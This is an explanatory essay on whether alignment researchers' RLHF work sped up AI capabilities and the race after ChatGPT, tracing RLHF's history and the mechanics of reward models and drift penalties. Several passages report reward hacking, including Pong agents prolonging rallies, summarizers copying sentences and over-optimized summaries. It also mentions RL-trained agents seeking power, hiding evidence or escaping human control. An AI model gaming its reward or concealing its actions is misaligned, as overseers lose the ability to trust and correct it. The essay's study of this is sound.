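# RLHF and ChatGPT: did alignment research speed up AI capabilities?

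## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted to make advanced AI safe did much of the early work. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF, and its success drew a lot of money and several large competitors into AI. People who work on AI safety have argued ever since about whether they helped to speed up the technology they were worried about.

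The best-known exchange took place in January 2023, two months after the launch. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended several years of his own work, writing that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that simpler training worked nearly as well, that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it came to matter more, and that safety researchers were too few, and too little concerned with speed, to account for much of the field's total progress. Oliver Habryka replied that he was very confused to read this so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was about the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks", meaning that it removed an obstacle that had kept language models from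 becoming a mass product.

Richard Ngo renewed the charge in a broader form in *What just happened?* (August 2026). He argued that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had done much of the work of advancing AI in the name of safety. He wrote that very little distinguished the papers that led from early RLHF to OpenAI's first commercial use of it from what a far-sighted person trying to maximize capabilities would have done.

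Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that he had joined its board. Habryka ran LessWrong, the online forum where much of this argument took place. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021.

### What a base model does, and what further training adds

A large language model begins as a base model, which is trained to predict the next word across a vast amount of text but not to follow instructions. It can contain a lot of knowledge and still be awkward to use, because the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer.

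OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a model called InstructGPT, gives an example in which a user asks for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same sort, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This was a plausible continuation of the text, since a line like the user's might well come from a list of exercises, but it didn't help the user. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who by then headed alignment research at OpenAI, called next-word prediction "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

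Skilled users could get round the problem by writing an opening that a good answer would continue, but this took effort and did not always work. One commenter under Christiano's post wrote that even after careful coaxing the base model tended to repeat itself and soon degenerated. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, opens by stating that making language models bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent. Fortune (2022) described the difficulty as an alignment problem in the only product OpenAI was then selling. The defect bothered both safety researchers and paying customers, which is a large part of why the two sides can describe the same work so differently.

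OpenAI dealt with it in two steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called imitation learning, in which contractors wrote good answers to customers' requests and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to imitate them. The second was RLHF. Contractors ranked several of the model's own outputs, OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Unlike SFT, RLHF gives the model feedback on its own attempts, including bad ones, and lets people judge answers that they could not have written themselves.

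One of the main disputes is how much RLHF adds after SFT. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by imitation on good dialogues. Habryka thought that good imitation data would have been much more painful to produce and that the resulting model would have been harder to control, especially to keep from saying controversial things. People also use the term RLHF loosely, so they can agree on how OpenAI trained a model but disagree on whether that was RLHF. Some apply the term to any training on human ratings, including imitation of the highest-rated outputs. The stricter sense requires a reward model and reinforcement learning against it.

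OpenAI reported that after both steps, its contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Because GPT-3 had been through neither step, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from RLHF alone. OpenAI also suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training and so could teach the model little that was new.

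### Alignment, capabilities and spillover

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Both definitions are based on the purpose of the work, which does not determine its effects. For example, a method invented to make a model obey may also make it easier to sell.

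RLHF is the standard example. OpenAI presented InstructGPT as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. In *OpenAI's alignment plans*, the company reported that customers on average preferred InstructGPT to the base models, but said it did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). For AGI, alignment researchers were aiming for scalable oversight, meaning methods for judging AI work that people cannot easily evaluate unaided, and RLHF was supposed to be a step toward it. In one such method, debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

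Spillover is the effect of safety research on capabilities, investment or the pace of AI; some papers call it a capabilities externality. Research can have this effect without giving AI systems new abilities. Christiano argued that RLHF does not appear to increase the capabilities most relevant to danger, and that its effect comes indirectly, from making AI systems more useful. Useful systems bring in revenue, which pays for larger models. His critics mostly have the same mechanism in mind but think its effect was much larger.

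Measuring spillover requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if a piece of work had not been done. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work soon afterwards. Suppose a safety team invents a technique that earns a billion dollars, and a rival with no interest in safety would have found it six months later. The team is then responsible for the six-month head start and its effects, which may be large or small, rather than for the billion dollars.

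Another commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each made a counterfactual difference equal to the whole company, and together their shares equal twice the company. So OpenAI's leadership, Google's decisions and better chips could all have had large effects too without refuting a large estimate for RLHF. Nobody can observe the world without RLHF, and Ngo's deeper complaint is that this leaves researchers free to imagine whichever alternative history justifies what they already wanted to do.

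### Why faster progress would count as a cost

The people in this dispute think that sufficiently capable AI could escape human control or otherwise cause a catastrophe, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably. Safety research and legislation both take time, and anything that shortens timelines (the expected time until AI is powerful enough to transform society or threaten it) leaves less time for them.

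Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement produces better researchers. He thinks the field could make more algorithmic progress within six months of full automation than in the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Developers also train AI agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide evidence of what they have done. He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these numbers are subjective beliefs and do not come from a model. They concern the situation in 2026 and don't directly measure the effects of RLHF, but they show why even a modest acceleration would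 matter to someone who accepts them.

One can also worry about faster AI progress without expecting AI to rebel. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger is the power superhuman AI would give whoever uses it, for instance to design a lethal virus. Guardrails on one company's model do little to reduce that danger if others can build models without them or easily remove them. He therefore thinks much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities while leaving the world just as vulnerable to them. If he is right, RLHF could have made models completely obedient and still have done harm.

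Another harm is racing, in which developers speed up or take more risk because they fear that rivals will get ahead. Apart from shorter timelines, Habryka's greatest worry about ChatGPT was that it would bring more companies into the field, and that regulation would be much harder once Microsoft and Google were both committed.

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe do not accept that getting advanced AI sooner is worse, mainly because of the idea of an overhang. An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power or unnoticed abilities in existing models, which developers could later take up all at once. Christiano argued in 2023 that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt jump when they found out. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen late, when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous level.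 On those assumptions, the length of that late period matters more than when it begins, and an early start might even lengthen it. Ngo considers such arguments slippery because they can be used to justify speeding up almost anything. He does not say he is confident that acceleration has been bad for the world. He is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power, and he proposes standards for choosing research on that basis.

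### The claim as a chain

The accusation that safety research set off the AI race combines several claims, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each. It helps to state them as questions.

1. Was RLHF safety research at all, or was it ordinary product development by people who happened to care about safety?
2. Did it make language models more usable, and by how much compared with SFT and other cheaper methods?
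3. Did that usability explain ChatGPT's success? The chat interface was free and easy to use, the underlying model was better than GPT-3, and much of the public had never tried a language model before.
4. Would others have done the same work anyway, and if so, how much later?
5. How much did the launch speed things up, whether one measures in dollars of investment or in weeks off the timeline?

The first question affects how much the episode should warn people choosing safety projects. If RLHF was really product development, the episode would carry little warning for them, even though RLHF may have accelerated AI just as much. The other four questions concern the size of the effect, and a small answer to any one of them keeps the total small. Even if RLHF transformed the product, it cannot have moved AI forward by years if a competitor would have had it by the following spring. The same is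 true if nobody else would have found the method but a chatbot without it would have been just as popular.

The safety benefits of RLHF matter for judging whether any speed-up in AI was worth it, but not for judging whether RLHF caused one. Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, made roughly this point in a comment below Ngo's essay. He agreed that many of Ngo's examples of alignment work raising the commercial value of AI seemed right, but found them far from decisive because Ngo had simply assumed that the benefits were close to nil.

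The people quoted most often hold positions somewhere between "RLHF caused the race" and "RLHF made no difference." Habryka attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, but he was estimating a contribution to a race that also had other causes. Christiano played down RLHF but allowed that one could reasonably call OpenAI's release of ChatGPT a really destructive decision. He thought a stronger charge than the one against RLHF was that people with safety motives had helped to train large language models in the first place.

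## Why alignment researchers developed RLHF

Most of the people who turned RLHF into a practical method wanted to make advanced AI safe, and RLHF was the first step in their specific plan for doing so. The idea of training machines on human preferences predated their work. They knew early on that RLHF would make AI more useful, and their plan also gave some of them a reason to build much larger language models.

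### The plan

Christiano published his first post on the subject in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full-time. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explains the reasoning he had then and still holds. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the model to produce actions they rate highly. Other alignment researchers were trying to specify human values formally, or to define what it would mean for an AI to accept correction or have little impact on the world.

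Christiano expected simple versions of his approach to run into trouble, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and an AI that behaved well in training might later turn on its overseers too quickly for anyone to respond. He had ideas for dealing with these problems, but before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, weren't interested. They thought the basic strategy would fail simply because human evaluations cost too much. He worked on RLHF partly to remove that objection. He also thought that much existing alignment research would matter only if learning from people took an impractical amount of data, so it was worth finding out whether it did.

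His other reason was that the harder methods also train a model on scarce human judgements, and nobody could build them before getting plain RLHF to work. Alignment researchers were discussing three such methods by 2018.

- In iterated amplification, Christiano's own proposal, a person judges a model's answer to a hard question by asking the model easier subquestions. Training on these judgements improves the model, which can then help the person to judge harder questions still.
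- In debate, a human judge decides which of the two opposing models said the most true and useful thing. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an able opponent, so that the judge can supervise models more capable than any person.
- In recursive reward modeling, which Leike worked on at DeepMind, people use RLHF to train assistants on tasks they can judge. The assistants then help them to judge harder tasks, on which they train the next assistants.

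In his 2019 slides *Safety at OpenAI*, Geoffrey Irving explained why plain RLHF would not be enough. Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017 and helped devise debate as an alignment method, sketched a graph in which the reward that people predict diverges from the actual reward once AI is stronger than they are. He proposed that AI systems help supervise other AI systems. So when OpenAI later said that it did not expect RLHF to align AGI, it was repeating what its safety researchers had thought all along.

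In *What just happened?* Ngo points out that Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the idea that imitating people is safe, yet the language model papers all added reinforcement learning, which improved performance. Ngo thinks people who were afraid of reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to pioneer RLHF. The 2019 slides contain at least a partial answer. Irving noted there that amplification by pure imitation "sticks closer to human" behavior, but that it was unclear whether imitation would be enough. He may have been wrong to go beyond imitation, but he had considered the trade-off before OpenAI had a commercial language model.

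The researchers also disagreed about how far good behavior learned in training would generalize. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled arguing about this with Dario Amodei in 2018 or 2019. Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, thought one could train a model on a lot of good behavior, scale it up and expect the good behavior to generalize. Irving expected some kind of break between human level and superintelligence, where none of the training data would apply. If Irving remembers this correctly, Amodei saw human feedback as closer to the whole solution than Irving or Christiano did.

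### Learning from preferences before 2017

The idea of training machines on human judgements developed independently of alignment research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the first RLHF paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, cites a long line of earlier work. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, a system that learns to predict the rewards a person gives an agent as it acts. From 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a series of papers on preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people rank an agent's behaviors instead of scoring them. Other groups had used human feedback to train systems to control a prosthesis and manage a dialogue.

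Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two of the papers by Akrour's group, and claimed that only the scale was new. Akrour's group had worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones, and had assumed that the reward was a simple function of hand-chosen features. Christiano's team used neural networks and worked on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and video games that the agent saw only as images.

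Alignment researchers can take credit or blame for making RLHF work with modern neural networks at a reasonable cost, but not for the underlying idea.

### The 2017 experiments

The experiments worked as follows. A contractor watched two clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model gave every moment in a clip a score, and the scores added up to a total for the clip. The researchers turned the totals for two clips, A and B, into a predicted probability that the person would choose A:

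P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the two totals. If they are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's total is one point higher, it is about 73%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one will beat the other. Training fitted these predictions to people's actual choices. The agent learned at the same time, and people kept comparing clips of its newest behavior.

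The team first tried tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real score. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained by the same algorithm on the real score, apparently because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to finish the first level. The team then taught behaviors that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

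These results addressed the objection about cost. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labor at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on human feedback would soon bring little benefit, because computing already cost about as much as the labor.

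They also found a small case of the problem that worries alignment researchers. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what mattered, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" stated a safety purpose. It connected the difficulty of writing good reward functions with concerns about misalignment, and ended with the hope that powerful systems could serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals." But most of its argument was practical. Many useful tasks, such as scrambling an egg, have no obvious reward function, and the paper's method could learn one from a small amount of human feedback. A reader who didn't know who wrote the paper could have taken it for ordinary machine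 learning research.

That is weak evidence about motive, because safety had little standing in the field and researchers had reason to present their work in practical terms. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one of them calls *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei worked on, "almost a kind of political project." He had talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

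The authors' careers reveal more about their motives. Besides Christiano and Amodei, the authors included Leike and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. According to Ngo, Legg had given talks on the risks of AGI before the company existed. The host of a later Stanford lecture, *Language and Human Alignment*, introduced Leike as someone who had been thinking about the alignment problem for over ten years.

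### From backflips to text

Christiano regarded language as the most important domain for studying both RLHF and alignment. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later developed the first GPT model, helped him build a prototype using an LSTM, a kind of neural network that transformers have since replaced in most language work. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and a first version of amplification around the end of that year. He later wrote that both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Irving was even more convinced that language mattered, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on it.

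That team published its first results in September 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. In the easier tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

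A model trained only to please a reward model soon finds nonsense that scores well. To prevent this the team subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

In this formula, r is the reward model's score for output y given text x. The probabilities that the new model and the original model give to that output are π and ρ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The new model loses reward when it favors text that the original would rarely produce, so it tends to stay fluent.

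Summarizing Reddit posts and news articles went less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The models became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers," which skipped irrelevant openings and then mostly copied whole sentences from the source. In the news summaries, 98% of sentences were copied. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The model had learned what labelers rewarded, but this was not what the researchers had wanted from a summary.

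In a more alarming case, a programming mistake reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

Ziegler and colleagues, safety researchers at OpenAI, called the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective." The safety reason was that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all require people and models to communicate, and people express complex ideas in natural language. The capability reason was that imitation alone does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes its own text. Three years before ChatGPT, they also wrote that dialogue was a particularly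 good use for human feedback, because it is difficult to define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part in it. They may not have foreseen a commercial race, but they must have expected the method to be useful.

### The handover to product work

Irving left for DeepMind soon afterwards and Christiano took over the team. In 2020 it published a follow-up on summarization, and by then Christiano thought the method was ready for use in products. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, and the group doing it became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Others began studying simple tasks where people needed a model's help with part of the work, which was closer to the original plan. At the start of 2021 Christiano left to concentrate on theory, and Leike, who moved from DeepMind that year, took over from him.

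Whether RLHF was safety research therefore depends on the period. Until around 2020, a small group of alignment researchers was testing the first part of a plan on systems with no commercial value. After that, OpenAI was also using RLHF to improve a product, whatever the researchers hoped to learn. In the comments under his post, Christiano said his team was working on RLHF "before it was a big deal commercially," and that doing it early let researchers start on the next thing sooner. This fits the history, but it also means he expected the method to become commercially important at some point.

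### Scaling up models so that RLHF would work

Safety researchers may have sped up AI in a second way, regardless of how much RLHF improved any product. Weak language models can learn little from human feedback about complicated matters, so these researchers had a reason to want stronger models.

In the conversation that Anthropic published, one of the founders recalls that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up," since the existing models weren't smart enough for it. Ngo quotes similar remarks from two histories of the AI industry. For *Empire of AI*, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model that people could give feedback on, strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences." For *The Infinity Machine*, Irving told Sebastian Mallaby that the team had struggled for a while to get models to obey instructions,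 then decided to "just make the language models stronger." Amodei's remark deserves the most weight because he made it more than three years before ChatGPT, so it can't be an excuse he thought of after the race had begun.

"The whole reason" is still an exaggeration. Another founder says in the same conversation that the scaling work belonged to Amodei's safety team because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. The 2019 slides support this, as they list four safety teams, and one of them, Foresight, studied how neural networks scale. They also list natural language among OpenAI's key capability projects. The first GPT model was mainly the work of Radford and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Ngo believes that Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips partly to extend OpenAI's lead over China.

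There is also some doubt about whether model size was what held RLHF back. The failure of the 2017 prototype suggests it was. But when Ziegler and colleagues got disappointing summaries in 2019, they thought the main problem was the quality of their human data.

Christiano's part in this is disputed. Mallaby names him with Amodei and Irving as someone who favored aggressive scaling. Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI while Irving supported it. When Christiano says that training language models is a stronger charge against safety-minded people than RLHF is, he is referring to a decision that, by his account, he disagreed with. But he still counts early language model training when he estimates how much his own work at OpenAI accelerated AI.

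Irving argued for language models when he joined DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, doubted that a system could learn enough from language without experience of the real world. According to Mallaby, Irving reproduced "Language Is Enough," a paper he had written at OpenAI, for his new colleagues. The paper argued that language already contains what people have learned from that experience. Irving also knew, but could not say outright, that OpenAI had models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance" toward language models. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

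Irving later left the company to work for the British government. Explaining the move, he wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day."

### WebGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistants

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who were concerned about safety trained language models to answer questions. Each project had a stated safety purpose and also brought its company closer to a chatbot.

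At OpenAI, John Schulman worked on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet while answering questions. Ngo, by then a colleague, remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Ngo believes ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web."

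People who knew Schulman disagree about his motives. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that he would have dropped RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this and thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Both were guessing, and Schulman's record fits either view. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but most of his work was on reinforcement learning in general.

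DeepMind's project was Sparrow, a dialogue model that Irving's team trained with RLHF. The title of their paper gives the aim as improving the alignment of dialogue agents through targeted human judgements. Irving said in the 80,000 Hours interview that Sparrow mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it on some poetry, he said, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote horrible racist poems. Irving saw this as a lesson about alignment, because good behavior in one domain had not carried over to another. Ngo considers the project important to the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and quotes Hassabis as saying that he had expected the method to fail because it "seemed too easy."

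Amodei and several colleagues had meanwhile left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. The company's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, set out to train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a second applied RLHF to the same end. The first paper argued that alignment researchers once had a good excuse for working on theory or narrow problems, because there was no broadly capable AI to study, but that large language models had removed this excuse and it was time to "tackle alignment directly."

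Ngo objects that Anthropic was building a new assistant, the predecessor of its commercial model Claude, so that it would have one to make safe, rather than making an existing assistant safer. He says he doesn't know which authors sincerely believed they were helping alignment more than capabilities and which were rationalizing. Their argument still has some force, because nobody can observe how an assistant misbehaves until somebody has built one. But it applies equally well to every later, more capable assistant.

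## How RLHF changes a language model

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages. It first fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations of good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then trained a reward model on human comparisons of different responses, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

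### Demonstrations

According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who were good at spotting sensitive content and who tended to agree with its researchers. These labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the results. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), works like the original training. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually comes next. The only difference is the text, which now consists of requests followed by good answers.

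The labelers made up most of these requests, because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. In January 2021, a year before it announced InstructGPT, OpenAI let customers try an early version trained only to imitate demonstrations. The requests they typed became the main material for the two later stages.

Even when the examples are good, imitation does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Making up a fact and picking a different synonym both count simply as departures from the example. The model also learns to reproduce the worse examples along with the better ones.

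### Comparisons and the reward model

In the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each prompt yielded between six and 36 pairs of answers to compare. Judging answers can also be easier than writing demonstrations, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

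OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters that outputs a single score, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x instead of predicting the next word. The team used the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that Christiano and colleagues had applied to clips of robots, to turn these scores into predictions of which answer a labeler would prefer. If one answer scores 1.2 and another 0.2, the one-point gap again means a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the first.

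Training compares these predictions with what labelers chose. The error for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the labeler chose the first answer and 1.31 if the labeler chose the second. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average error.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the labelers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. The reward model predicts that a labeler would prefer an answer scoring 1.2 to a typical demonstration about 77% of the time. RLHF trains the language model toward higher scores, so the model can surpass the people who wrote the demonstrations, while training on the demonstrations alone only teaches it to imitate them.

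The reward model predicted labelers' choices nearly as well as another person would have. In a test on separate groups of labelers, reward models correctly predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of new labelers 70% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

The third stage uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The policy is the system that chooses actions, which here is the language model choosing what words to write. The model writes an answer to a customer's prompt, and the reward model scores it. Another network, called the value function, estimates what score to expect. PPO makes the words in a better-than-expected answer more likely and the words in a worse-than-expected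 answer less likely. It gives no extra credit for changing a word's probability by more than about 20% in one round, so a single lucky answer cannot change the model drastically. InstructGPT wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts in this stage, and nobody had to label the answers.

Many small updates can still move a model far from where it started, so OpenAI also subtracted a drift penalty from the reward, as its safety researchers had in 2019. The starting point is now the SFT model, which gives answer y to prompt x the probability π_SFT(y|x). The penalty is β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)), where π is the model in training, β is the strength of the penalty and log is the natural logarithm.

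Suppose β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used. If the second of the two earlier answers is exactly as likely as it was under the SFT model, it keeps its reward of 0.2. Suppose the first has become much more likely, with a log ratio of 18, which was the average drift of one of their models. That is a factor of about 66 million, but in a 36-word summary it only takes a 65% increase in the probability of each word. The penalty is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9, which lowers the first answer's reward from 1.2 to 0.3 and its lead from 1.0 to 0.1. At a log ratio of 20 the two answers tie, and beyond that the second has the higher reward even though people would probably prefer the first.

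The penalty also changes what the ideal result of training would be. Without it, the ideal model would respond to each prompt with whatever answer scored highest, however strange. With it, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_SFT(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here exp is the exponential function. If the SFT model is equally likely to write either answer, the ideal model is exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million, times as likely to write the first as the second. So a penalty this small has little effect on the choice between two answers that the SFT model might well have written. It mostly rules out text that the SFT model would almost never have written, such as nonsense that happens to get a high score.

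Stiennon and colleagues varied β to test how far they could push a model toward high scores. Labelers liked the summaries better after light training but less as training went further, and eventually the summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people thought were worse. The InstructGPT team found that a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best and that 0 and 2 both gave poor results.

### The summarization experiment

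Stiennon and colleagues, on a team Christiano led, returned to summarizing Reddit posts, where poor labeling had spoiled the results in 2019. They sent labelers large batches of comparisons, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the ones who did worst. Labelers also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities in the summaries. By the end, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The team collected 64,832 comparisons.

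"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" measured how often labelers preferred each model's summaries to those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. An RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, won 43%. When both models had 6.7 billion parameters, labelers gave a perfect score to 45% of the RLHF model's summaries and 20% of the imitation model's. The RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap in preference rates between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models.

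This is good evidence that RLHF improved on the particular supervised training the team used. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, because the imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the RLHF models were trained using thousands of hours of careful labeling. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that in a fair comparison, labelers would have spent a similar amount of time writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, but they did not run one because it was too expensive.

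### InstructGPT, compared with what?

InstructGPT applied the method to almost everything OpenAI's customers asked for. Nearly half of their prompts were requests to write something, such as a story, and only 8% were chat. To test the results, labelers compared different answers to the same prompts, which came from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training.

Labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. This is the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, and a good prompt could have achieved some of it. Two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour looking for a prefix that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. When GPT-3 was given the best prefix they found, labelers preferred InstructGPT only 71% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between the models shrank from about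 1.7 points to about 0.9, so a couple of hours of prompt-writing recovered roughly half the gain.

Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model isolates the effect of RLHF, and labelers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. The researchers don't state the size of InstructGPT next to this figure, but it was presumably the 175-billion-parameter version, the same size as their SFT baseline. A 73% win rate is a substantial advantage, especially since labelers disagree with each other too often for a rate near 100% to be possible. But a preference rate doesn't show whether the SFT model would have been good enough to sell. The figures are also too imprecise to rank every alternative. InstructGPT beat the SFT model and GPT-3 with a good prompt at almost the same rate, even though the researchers considered the SFT model better of the two.

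Ngo confuses the two comparisons. In *What just happened?*, he answers Christiano by quoting OpenAI's statement that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to "a 175B GPT-3 model", and adds in brackets that the larger model had been "trained with supervised fine-tuning". The larger model was plain GPT-3. The InstructGPT team writes that the two models differ only in InstructGPT's further training on human data, which would be false if the larger one had been through SFT. The result therefore doesn't show that RLHF beat SFT with a model about a hundredth the size.

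Ngo's mistake is understandable, because the figure he cites, the first in the InstructGPT paper, rates every model, including plain GPT-3, by how often labelers preferred it to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The figure therefore plots the comparison he had in mind, but the sentence he quotes is about a different one. He would have done better to cite the 73% result, or the summarization experiment, where a small RLHF model beat a much larger supervised one.

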